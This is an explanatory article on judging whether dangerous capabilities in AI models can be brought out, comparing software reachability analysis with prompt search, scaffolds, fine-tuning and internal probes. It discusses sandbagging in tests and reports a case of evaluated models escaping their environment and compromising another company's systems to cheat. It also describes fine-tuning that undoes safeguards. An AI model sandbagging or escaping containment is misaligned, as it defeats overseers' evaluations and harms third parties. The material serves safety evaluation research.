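# Latent dangerous capabilities in AI models and how to tell whether they can be reached

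## The idea of reachability in software security

An AI model can have a capability that never appears in its ordinary behaviour and may surface only under an unusual prompt, with the right tools, or after a little extra training. If the capability is dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, the people responsible for the model need to know whether anyone could bring it out. Software engineers have long worked on a similar problem. Programs routinely contain flawed code that they never run, and engineers use reachability analysis to look for a route to that code from the places where a program starts or where outsiders can act on it. The method saves a great deal of work, but it misses some routes, and in some programs it misses most of them.

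### Dependencies, call graphs and entry points

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They borrow libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code for jobs such as encryption or image processing. The libraries a program relies on are called its dependencies, and they have dependencies of their own, so a program usually includes code that its programmers never chose and may never have heard of. *Using Program Analysis to Identify the Use of Vulnerable Functions* (Hagberg, Hell and Reichenbach, 2021) cites an industry audit in which open-source code made up 70% of the average codebase.

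A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. When somebody discloses one, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives it a CVE number and a public record of the library versions it affects. Scanning tools take an inventory of a program's components, called a software bill of materials (SBOM), and compare each name and version with those records. A match means that the program includes a library with a known flaw, but the flaw may be in a part of the library that the program never uses.

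To find out, engineers draw a call graph. A function is a named piece of code that can call other functions. In the graph, each function is a point, and each possible call is an arrow, or edge, from the caller to the function it calls. Execution can begin only at certain functions, called entry points. The developers of the Go language count these functions as entry points: the main function, the functions that run at start-up, and every function that a package offers to outside code.

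Take an invented photo-sharing program with five functions, the last three of them from an image library:

```
main → handle_upload → make_thumbnail → read_png

read_tiff   (vulnerable; nothing calls it)
```

A reachability tool first marks `main`. It then marks every function that a marked function calls, and repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark. Here it marks four functions. No path leads from `main` to `read_tiff`, so the tool reports the vulnerability as unreachable, even though a version-matching scanner would flag the library.

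There are two ways to get the graph. Static analysis examines the code without running it and tries to list every call that could happen. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records the calls that do happen. Neither gives an exact answer for all programs, because, as Hagberg and colleagues point out, whether software calls a library in a way that triggers a given flaw is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle it in every case.

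A path to vulnerable code is also not enough for a working attack. In *SCARVA*, Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) call an application affected only if an attacker controls a path from its exposed surface to the vulnerable code and the program can get into a state that triggers the flaw. The web server nginx 1.4.7, with the version of the OpenSSL library that contained the Heartbleed bug, met both conditions because anyone who could connect to it over HTTPS could trigger the bug. The database MongoDB 8.2.6 includes a vulnerable version of the compression library Brotli, but Barsch and colleagues class it as not affected because its default settings never select Brotli for network messages. An operator who changed those settings would need a new assessment.

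### What the method saves

Version matching alone produces many false alarms. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, ran two popular scanners over open-source projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP, then audited 16 of the projects by hand. The audit confirmed 9 of the 113 vulnerabilities the scanners had reported in those 16, so 92.0% of the reports were false positives. Ten of the false alarms came from one Ruby library, activesupport, and nearly all of those concerned attacks over the web. The project using the library relied on a small, unrelated part of it and never loaded the vulnerable modules.

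Zhou and colleagues then checked whether each project used the particular functions that the reports named. This cut the 113 reports to 42 and kept all 9 real ones. By those counts, the check removed 71 of 104 false alarms, or 68%, though the paper gives 61.9%.

Most vulnerability databases describe the affected functions only in prose, so this check is hard to automate at scale. Go's database lists them in machine-readable form, and Zhou and colleagues automated the check there. Across 12 Go projects, it reduced the number of reported vulnerabilities from 121 to 31. The number fell from 10 to 1 for the monitoring system Prometheus, but only from 12 to 6 for the web server Caddy. The automated check looked for the vulnerable function's name in the compiled program's symbol table, which lists the functions that remain after the compiler discards unused code. This is cruder than searching for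 a path, because a function can remain in the table even if no path leads to it. Go (2022) gives the same warning in the documentation for its own scanner, govulncheck, which can search a call graph when it has the source code but must rely on symbols when it has only the compiled program.

How many alerts the method rules out depends heavily on how cautious it is. Hagberg and colleagues built call graphs for 114 Java projects and found 2,741 cases in which a project used a dependency with a known vulnerability, but they could rule out only 545, about 20%. Their tool treated every function that had changed between the vulnerable release and the repaired one as potentially vulnerable, and it erred towards including calls in its call graph. Both choices make a "reachable" verdict more likely. The 92.0% figure comes from a small audit that did not consider several ways in which programs call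 code indirectly, so a few of the alerts it counted as false could be reachable. The audit is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but weaker evidence of the exact rate.

### Soundness and missed calls

An engineer wastes time when a vulnerability is wrongly marked as reachable. If it is wrongly marked as unreachable, it comes off the list of things to fix, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. How far an "unreachable" result can be trusted therefore depends on whether the call graph includes every call the program can make.

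Write *T* for the set of calls that could occur in at least one possible run of the program. Foo, Yeo and colleagues (2019), in *The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis*, describe this ideal graph as the union of the graphs of all possible runs. Write *D* for the calls that somebody has recorded by running the program, and *S* for the calls that a static tool draws. *D* always lies inside *T*, because a recorded call has happened. A static call graph is sound when *T* lies inside *S*, so that the tool has left out nothing that could occur. If the graph is sound and has no path from any entry point to a function, no run can reach that function. A sound graph may also contain calls that never happen, and a tool is more precise the fewer of these it draws. (The word has a second life: as Smaragdakis (2016) notes, a "sound" dynamic analysis is typically one that warns only of true bugs,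 which is nearly the reverse.)

Real tools are deliberately unsound. In the 2015 manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits and colleagues wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program tool that did not purposely leave out some possible behaviour. To handle an awkward language feature soundly, a tool has to assume that the feature might do anything. This adds so many calls that never happen to the graph that the result is too large to compute or too imprecise to use.

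Suppose the programmers of the photo-sharing program update its image library, and the new `make_thumbnail` has one extra line. For any file that is not a PNG, that line joins "read_" to the file's extension and calls the function with that name. An upload called `holiday.tiff` now runs `read_tiff`. That call isn't written out anywhere in the code, so a static tool may miss it and draw no edge for it.

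*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives a real example in Java. The program stores the word "Target" in a variable and loads the class of that name on the next line. Anyone reading the code can see which class will load, but the analysis tool OPAL resolves such names only when the programmer writes them directly into the call. OPAL therefore left the edge out of its call graph without warning, and a user would have taken the code behind that edge for unreachable.

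Static analysis can miss much of the code that a program runs. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) ran 13 static tools on 1,000 Android apps, then ran each app for five minutes with random input and logged what it executed. On average, the tools' call graphs lacked 61% of the methods (functions belonging to a class) that ran. Because the random input exercised only 8% of an average app's methods, Samhi and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound. This holds for the number of missed methods, since running the apps more can only reveal more of them, but the percentage could rise or fall. They also tested the tools on Scylla, Android malware that starts its harmful code indirectly through the phone's job scheduler, and only 4 of the 13 could trace a path to the trigger.

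*When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) takes the closest look at verdicts that code is unreachable. It covers two small Python programs: asciinema, which records terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains. The researchers built the programs' call graphs with the code-analysis tool Joern. In asciinema, the graph led from the entry points to just 11 of 134 functions, so the analysis judged the other 123 unreachable. When the researchers ran the program, its own unchanged test script executed 86 of the 123. Further scenarios, which they wrote after seeing the verdicts, brought the total to 113. In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions judged unreachable ran.

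Four missing edges explain 50 of the 113 wrong verdicts. When asciinema starts, it stores the command that the user has picked, such as "record" or "play", as a value, and later calls whatever that value holds. The graph had no edge for this kind of call. Three missing edges around this switching point cut off 27 functions that ran, and a fourth, where the recording function is the default value of a parameter, cut off another 23. The number of missing edges is a poor guide to the number of wrong verdicts, because the effect of each edge depends on how much code is reachable only through it. Comparing the result with a second call graph does not necessarily reveal the errors. Other researchers had earlier drawn a call graph of asciinema by hand, and 66 functions were unreachable in both that graph and Joern's, but 57 of them ran.

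Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski picked these two programs from a benchmark partly because Joern's graph and the hand-drawn one disagreed about them, so 113 out of 123 is not an estimate of the error rate for Python programs in general. It is the minimum number of errors for asciinema, because a function that runs is reachable, and all 113 ran. Running a program can't prove that a "not reachable" verdict is right, however. The remaining 10 functions may be unreachable, or they may run only on an input that nobody tried. Sublist3r, for example, ran without a network connection, so its searches failed and the code that handles successful results never ran.

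For this reason the study's pipeline gives one of three verdicts: "reachable", "not reachable" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the graph does not support a conclusion, and a human reviewer still sees the finding. Deciding when to use it is hard. The pipeline changed "not reachable" to "unknown" when the graph looked incomplete around the function, for instance when no edges touched the function or when its name began with an underscore, which in Python often marks code that other parts of the system call implicitly. The rule changed 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema to "unknown" and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but none of the five that concerned security warnings. In asciinema's command switching, the missing edge was several calls above the functions it cut off, and the graph near those functions looked normal. Too few "not reachable" verdicts remained after the runs for the researchers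 to measure whether the rule separates wrong ones from right ones.

Rafieian and colleagues take a more promising approach by placing the warning where the analysis fails. They modified three Java tools to report each construct the tools could not follow, and on programs outside the training set the warnings flagged between 74% and 92% of the missed calls. Foo and colleagues tried another remedy, merging static and dynamic graphs, on four Java projects. In one project, static analysis had found a single place from which the program could reach vulnerable code, and running the project's tests revealed 3,616. Merging did not help in two of the four projects. For positive verdicts, the tool described in *FIKA* (2026) generates a scenario and runs it to confirm that the program reaches the vulnerable function.

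Vendors have adopted some of this caution in their commercial products. GitLab's *Static reachability analysis* checks whether an application imports a vulnerable package and reports "Yes", "Not Found" or, if the analysis did not run, "Not Available". GitLab tells users that "Not Found" does not guarantee that the package is unused.

### Terms for language models

A language model has no call graph to search, so the same question about a model needs a different vocabulary.

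A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, often many billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Programmers don't write these numbers, and no single one corresponds to a skill the way a function in ordinary code corresponds to a task. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

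A model processes text through a long series of layers. Each layer combines its input with the model's weights to produce new numbers, which become the next layer's input. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal activity, also called its activations. The activity differs with every input, while the weights stay the same. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can record the activity and change it partway through.

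The prompt is the text that goes into the model. It includes the user's question and usually much else, such as standing instructions from the developer, the earlier conversation, documents and search results. The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Changing the prompt changes the model's internal activity and its answer, but not its weights.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training the finished model further on a chosen, usually small, set of examples. Developers use it to adapt a general model to a narrower job or to change its manner. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do it, and some companies sell it as a service for models whose weights they keep private.

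The software around a model is its scaffold, or harness. It can give the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. In the basic mechanism described by Barsch and colleagues, the model writes a command in a special format, and a separate program carries it out, for example by running code or fetching a file, then returns the result as new text. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. A model that works this way is called an agent. Much of a good scaffold is routine. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examined the scaffolds from 72 runs and found two techniques in nearly all of them: code that reliably extracts the answer from the model's output, and a setting that makes the model always choose its most probable next token. Fine-tuning can have different effects from scaffolds. In *SIA* (2026), a model fine-tuned to write fast code for graphics processors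 arrived at designs that the original model never produced under any scaffold in the experiment.

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. A refusal is evidence of how the model responds to that request in that wording, but it is poor evidence of what the model can do, because a model may refuse to explain something it could explain well. Many companies also run separate filters that block requests or answers. To the user, a block can look just like a refusal, although the model may have had no part in it.

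Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task. An evaluator might rewrite the prompt many times, build a better scaffold, allow more attempts or fine-tune the model on similar problems, and each of these often raises the measured ability. A low score means little unless the evaluator reports how much of this they did.

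## Stating the question for an AI model

An assessor can test whether a model's hacking skill is reachable only after specifying the task, the success rate that counts, the actor, the actor's access and the budget. A security professional with a copy of the weights may succeed where a beginner with a chat account fails. A model that breaks into a practice network once in a thousand tries is a much larger worry if an attacker gets a million tries instead of ten.

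The actor matters because people bring very different resources to the same model. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder. A state or an expert laboratory already has much of the ladder, and AI may add some of the missing rungs. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a novice without centrifuges, but it may do more for a state that already has a nuclear industry.

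### A working definition

A task is reachable at budget *B* if some allowed intervention costing at most *B* makes the model succeed with probability at least *p*. For a given actor, this means:

```
there is an intervention i in A such that
cost(i) ≤ B   and   P(success on the task, given i) ≥ p
```

*A* is the set of all actions that the actor's access permits, such as rewording a prompt, connecting a tool, making a thousand attempts or fine-tuning the model. The actor's skill affects the resources needed, because work that takes an expert an afternoon may take a beginner months. In *LLM Capability Limits*, Liu (2026) builds a formal theory on a similar idea, in which the capability that a system realises at a given budget is the set of decision rules it can carry out within that budget.

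With the blanks filled in, the question might be whether a person with no security training, using an ordinary chat account with the company's filters on, can spend two weeks and $500 and get the model to solve at least half of a set of unseen intrusion exercises. Changing any of these details could change the answer.

If a strong actor can do everything a weak one can, using no more resources, then the weak actor can't reach any capability that the strong one can't. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this kind of reasoning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They took a "helpful-only" version of the company's o3 model, one that does not refuse requests, as an upper-bound proxy for what an adversary could get from the public version by defeating its refusals or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. With such a proxy, the assessor doesn't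 have to try every trick. The bound can still fail if the adversary has tools or information that the assessor did not give the test version.

The threshold *p* is needed because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so almost any text has some chance of appearing. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argued from a formal definition of meaning that prompts can bring a well-trained model to any meaning, "albeit with small probability". By that standard every meaning is reachable, and they also defined a stricter standard, almost certain reachability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds. Below the first, which is close to zero, success is effectively impossible. Above the second, the model solves the task reliably. Between the two, it solves the task only some of the time.

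How high *p* should be depends partly on whether the actor can recognise a success. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 95% at 299 attempts. An intruder can usually see immediately whether a network attack has worked, so a 1% success rate may be enough. Someone following laboratory instructions may find out only after weeks of work that the instructions were wrong, so they need a much higher rate. The assessor should therefore state whether *p* refers to one attempt or to a whole series. In the definition above, the intervention is the whole series, so its cost includes the failed attempts.

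### Three actors

The three actors below enter the system at different points.

| Actor | What the actor can change | What the company still controls | What uses up the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | The text going in, and any tools the service offers | The weights, standing instructions, filters and the account itself | Messages, fees, time, skill with prompts |
| Fine-tuning customer | The text and, through a choice of training examples, the weights | Which examples it accepts, how training runs, filters on the result | Examples, training fees, number of runs, later queries |
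| Holder of open weights | The weights, the internal activity and the scaffold | Nothing on the actor's own machines | Computing time, data, engineering skill |

Research on preventing distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, suggests a way to describe the chat user. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that a defence is meaningful only against an attacker specified by the number of queries, the number of distinct prompts and how they can interact with the service. Computing on the attacker's own machines is not counted. This description is too narrow for a beginner seeking dangerous help, who may lack the skill or time to continue long before running out of messages.

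A customer of a fine-tuning service can alter a model's weights without ever holding them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several teams that showed weaknesses through such services, and lists detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem. An assessor of a fine-tuning service should therefore describe how the service screens training data as part of the actor's access, and say how capable the actor is of defeating that screening.

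Someone who has a model's open weights can run it without the company's filters. Fine-tuning is the best-studied change they can make to the model, but Casper and colleagues also list removing parts of the network, merging it with another model and interfering with its internal activity. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the resources these changes require. Some count tokens, while others count training steps, computing or effort.

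When Wallace and colleagues assessed gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, they described the actor they had in mind in unusual detail. They assumed someone with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results), the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. They also assumed this person could not build a comparable model from scratch. By contrast, Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning, enough to test the most resistant protections, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. One budget is more than ten thousand times the other, though both actors hold the same weights, so "reachable by someone with the weights" is too vague to be a verdict.

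### Reachable sets of outputs

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, by choosing its inputs. A system's reachable set contains every output that some input can produce from a given starting state. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to prompts in *What's the Magic Word?*

In their set-up, the starting state is a text that the user cannot change, and the user may put a prompt of up to *k* tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that at least one such prompt produces. The researchers made the model always output its most probable next token, so each prompt had only one result. They call a model *k*-ε controllable on a collection of starting texts and target outputs if the target is outside the reachable set in at most a fraction ε of cases.

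They tested three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, on 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The target was the next token in the article. A search program looked for a prompt of one to ten tokens that would make the model produce the target, and found one more than 97% of the time on every model. When the targets were the 75 tokens the model ranked as most likely, it found prompts for at least 85% of them.

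The search did worse on targets spread evenly over the model's ranking, from its most likely token to its least likely, reaching only 46% of them on Falcon-7b. But in some cases, four prompt tokens or fewer made one of the model's least likely outputs its most likely one. So an output's low probability before anyone has tried to prompt for it is poor evidence that no prompt can produce it.

These percentages are lower bounds, since a search may miss a prompt that works. To show that an output is unreachable, Bhargava and colleagues proved a theorem about self-attention, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. The output of a self-attention layer is the sum of a contribution from the fixed text and one from the prompt. The prompt has to make up any difference between the fixed text's contribution and the target output, and each prompt token can supply only a limited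 correction. If the difference exceeds *k* times that limit, no prompt of *k* tokens can produce the target output. The proof covers only one layer, while a working model has many, with other operations between them.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, use sampling instead, which works on a whole model without looking inside it. The investigator chooses a starting text, a way of generating prompts and a measurement of the output with *N* possible results. The program then runs the model *m* times on randomly drawn prompts and records the results. Let *r* be the smallest share of runs that the investigator cares about, and δ the acceptable risk of error. If

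```
m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − r) )
```

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample includes every result that occurs in a share *r* or more of such runs.

With two possible results, safe and unsafe, and a 5% risk of error, it takes 368 runs to rule out unsafe results that occur in 1% of runs, and 3,688 to rule out those that occur in 0.1%. The formula requires no assumptions about how the model works, which is an advantage over the theorem about a single layer. But the guarantee applies only to prompts drawn in the way the investigator chose. An attacker searches for a prompt that works, and a wording that succeeds every time might turn up only once in a billion random draws. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer to other prompts, measurements or starting texts.

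They also tested controllability, a more demanding property. A model is controllable over a range of results if a user can reach all of them from every starting text, or in practice from nearly every one. The researchers asked three small open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, for a story with a given degree of formality, and told them after each try whether the result was too formal or too informal. Without worked examples in the prompt, no model covered the full range within five turns from at least 90% of the starting texts. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Control improved with size, though even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 where random output would miss by 0.33. Gemma3-4B did much better when asked for an odd or even number. Cheng and colleagues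 conclude from these tests of small language models and image generators that models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks".

Poor controllability should not reassure anyone assessing a dangerous capability. A company wants its product to follow instructions whatever came earlier in the conversation, but an attacker can often choose how the conversation starts and needs only one opening that works.

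### Reaching a string and reaching a competence

A model can output a sentence because the user asked it to repeat that sentence. Bhargava and colleagues exclude the case in which the prompt overwrites the output directly, but a prompt can supply the answer in many other ways. If a user pastes in a finished proof and the model returns it, the user learns nothing about the model's mathematical ability.

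*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as average performance, over a range of questions and prompt wordings, that stays well above a baseline when the wording changes slightly. This suggests that the assessor should settle the prompt, tools and any fine-tuning before drawing new problems of the same kind, so that the prompt cannot contain the answer to each one. In the working definition, "the task" should therefore mean a set of problems, with *p* as the success rate across the set.

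A prompt can also supply general knowledge. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Brien and others in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when its prompt included a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper. Whether a capability that requires such a text counts as reachable depends on the actor. If the text is public and the actor could find it, the budget should include the time and effort needed to find it. If only a specialist could have supplied the text, the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

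Liu similarly distinguishes two ways of using a budget. Extra reasoning helps a system make better use of the distinctions it can already draw, while new evidence or tools can change which distinctions it draws and what it can do about them. If two equally common cases look identical to a system but have opposite correct answers, more reasoning cannot raise its average accuracy on them above 50%, but one observation that tells them apart can. A test that only gives a model more time to think may therefore miss what the model could do for someone who supplies the right document.

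### Human adversaries and ordinary inputs

Even a fully specified adversary covers only part of the risk. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer treats elicitation as a way to put an upper bound on how well a model might perform in use, and he distinguishes two purposes. Human-bounding elicitation bounds the performance a person could get by interacting with the model or modifying it. Generalization-bounding elicitation bounds how dangerously the model might perform because something in its ordinary inputs unlocks behaviour that did not appear in tests. For example, a model might deliberately underperform in tests (sandbagging) and then perform at full strength in deployment.

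For either purpose, the developer uses a substitute at least as dangerous as what it replaces. A red team, people the developer asks to attack its system, replaces outside users, and a model set up to behave as badly as the developer fears replaces the deployed model.

Judging a red team means comparing its labour and skill with those of potential attackers. Clymer imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the likely lone-wolf terrorists and are more skilled. The team could not match the whole open-source community, but it could use the fine-tuning methods and scaffolds that community publishes, and so keep pace with lone attackers who draw on the same work.

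This comparison holds only while conditions stay the same. If the weights remain secure on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond to a bad result. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can reliably recall them, and Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month. An assessment of an open-weight model therefore needs to include its date and an estimate of how much elicitation will improve.

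The working definition suits the first purpose well, because a human adversary has access and a budget. For the second, the interventions are all the inputs the model will receive in use. Each takes almost no effort to supply, and a dangerous one can occur without an adversary looking for it. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the evaluation. If a red team failed to bring out an attack by prompting, that would be evidence about what lone criminals could do, but weaker evidence about what a model might do in a situation like that.

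### The EU Code of Practice

European policy has adopted part of this approach. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers providers of the most advanced models.

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits developers who sign it to using at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They aim to minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests, for instance by adjusting computing time, scaffolds and tools, and by fine-tuning. At a minimum, they match the elicitation ability of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and the setting in which they expect people to use the model, including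 equivalent scaffolds or tools. A recital in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, extends the assessment to the computing resources available when the model runs, as far as developers can reasonably foresee them.

The Code specifies some of the evaluators' resources. Signatories give them adequate computing and access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, and the text suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The Code sets no skill level or budget for someone misusing a model, although it does for someone trying to steal the model's weights. Its security rules describe an outside attacker not working for a state as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. For misuse, each signatory defines the actor through its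 own choice of risk scenario, so two companies could follow the same appendix and test against very different budgets.

Published reports contain parts of such a budget. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reporting of eight developers with the appendix. Its entries include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and, in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, results that count a success in any of five attempts. Knowing the number of attempts is useful, but the reader still has to judge whether the relevant misuser would stop at five.

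### Where the software analogy breaks

A language model has no call graph that could prove a skill unreachable, since ordinary prompts to a typical model all pass through the same sequence of layers. The theorem about a single self-attention layer proves that a particular output is unreachable, but it doesn't cover a skill or a whole model. A "not reachable" verdict on a whole model has to rest on failed attempts to reach the skill and on indirect evidence from the model's internals.

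A model's success is also a matter of degree, whereas a vulnerable function either runs or does not. The same model may solve 3% of a set of problems with a plain prompt and 40% with a good scaffold. Two assessors with identical results can reach opposite verdicts if one sets the threshold *p* at 1% and the other at 50%. Publishing the success rate at several budgets lets readers apply their own threshold.

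The largest difference is that fine-tuning changes the program under analysis. An attacker who uploads a strange file to the photo-sharing program can use only the calls that its code allows, but one who could rewrite the code could add a call to `read_tiff` or write the harmful code directly. Someone who has a model's weights is in much the same position as an attacker who can rewrite the code. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical defences can only make this harder.

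With an unlimited budget, the actor could replace the model entirely, so the question becomes trivial. A sensible upper limit on *B* is the actor's cost of getting the same capability elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues came close to applying this limit when they ruled out training a comparable model from scratch and compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that were already available. If one of those models does the task equally well, the capability in gpt-oss may be reachable but add little to the danger.

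Every verdict also applies only to a particular version of the model, and comparing versions after an upgrade can mislead in either direction. Liu gives a toy example in which a system must determine whether two binary digits differ. The old system receives only one digit and can do no better than guess. The new one receives both and could be right every time with enough resources, but at the given budget it can run only a rule that is always wrong. A test at that budget would rank the new system below the old one, while an actor with enough resources would find the new one better.

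## What probes of a model's internals can show

Tests show only what a model does with the prompts and tools that testers tried. Its internal activity may contain information that none of those tests brought out. An assessor who can record that activity can search it with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one kind of information in it. Probes have picked out right answers that a model failed to give in a thousand attempts. But those answers were single facts, and most dangerous skills take many correct steps.

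### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model encodes which answers to a question are right. The researcher collects questions with known answers, pairs each question with right and wrong answers, and labels the pairs. The model then processes each pair, and the researcher saves its activity at one layer and one position in the text, often the last token of the answer. This gives a list of numbers *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, typically thousands of them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

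```
score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)
```

Training adjusts the probe's weights until right answers tend to score high and wrong ones low. The language model does not change. The researcher usually trains one probe per layer, chooses the best layer using a second set of questions, and tests that layer's probe on a third set not used in either step. A common measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

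Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, showed that a probe can find the correct answer when the model outputs a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight open models on 12 kinds of true-or-false question, so that each model answered correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made systematic errors when "Bob" did. They trained probes only on prompts with "Alice" and then applied them to prompts with "Bob". In the middle layers, the probes mostly gave the correct answer while the model gave the wrong one. The best method closed 89% of the AUC gap between the untruthful and truthful settings, and 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones.

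That is encouraging for anyone worried about sandbagging. But the researchers knew there was something to find, because the same fine-tuning had also taught these models the correct answers, for Alice. An assessor looking for an unknown capability can't be sure that it exists.

### Controls for what the probe learned by itself

A probe is itself trained, so it may succeed by learning the task instead of reading the answer from the model. The risk is greatest when the prompt contains everything needed to work out the answer. As *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, the input to a deterministic model fixes its later activity, so that activity can only rearrange information already in the input. A powerful enough probe could use this information to work out an answer that the model hasn't computed.

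Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. The researcher trains a second probe of the same design on the same activity, but with random labels: each word, for instance, gets an arbitrary category that it keeps throughout. The model cannot have encoded these categories, so any success must come from the probe. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

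```
selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task
```

In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the real probes reached at least 99.97% accuracy on a task whose answer was odd or even, while the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%. Selectivity was therefore close to its maximum of 50 points. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy, which is one reason researchers favour linear probes.

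Random labels are a crude control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task can differ too much from the real one. In real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. A probe that memorises poorly may still exploit some other shortcut.

A better control preserves the suspected shortcut while removing any other signal the probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied internal states from a model's written reasoning into runs where it answered directly, and trained probes to predict which states would produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers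 therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate intact. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Sometimes the shortcut is visible in the text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small models to write conclusions to logical arguments, and trained probes to predict which conclusions were correct. They also tried predicting this from ten surface features of the answer, such as its length and format. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the surface features reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probe only 0.818. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, so the bad answers were easy to spot from their form.

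Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present. *Before the Choice* cites work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes can accurately read properties a model doesn't need for its task. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to remove or alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The state-copying experiment does something similar, since its labels record whether each state led to a right answer.

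### Right answers that a model never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful measurement of facts that a model encodes but does not express. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions of four kinds: who is married to a given person, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these questions because each has a single clear answer that is hard to guess.

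For every question they took the model's default answer, sampled 1,000 more, and had another language model mark each as right or wrong. If the samples did not include the reference answer from the dataset, which happened for 64% of questions, they added it by hand. They then scored all the candidates in several ways and defined knowledge, *K*, as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scored higher:

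```
K = pairs with the right answer scored higher / all right-wrong pairs
```

External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output. One is the probability that the model produces the answer, sometimes adjusted for length. Another is the probability that the model says "correct" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is right. The internal score comes from a linear probe. If the probe ranks the answers better than every external score does, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

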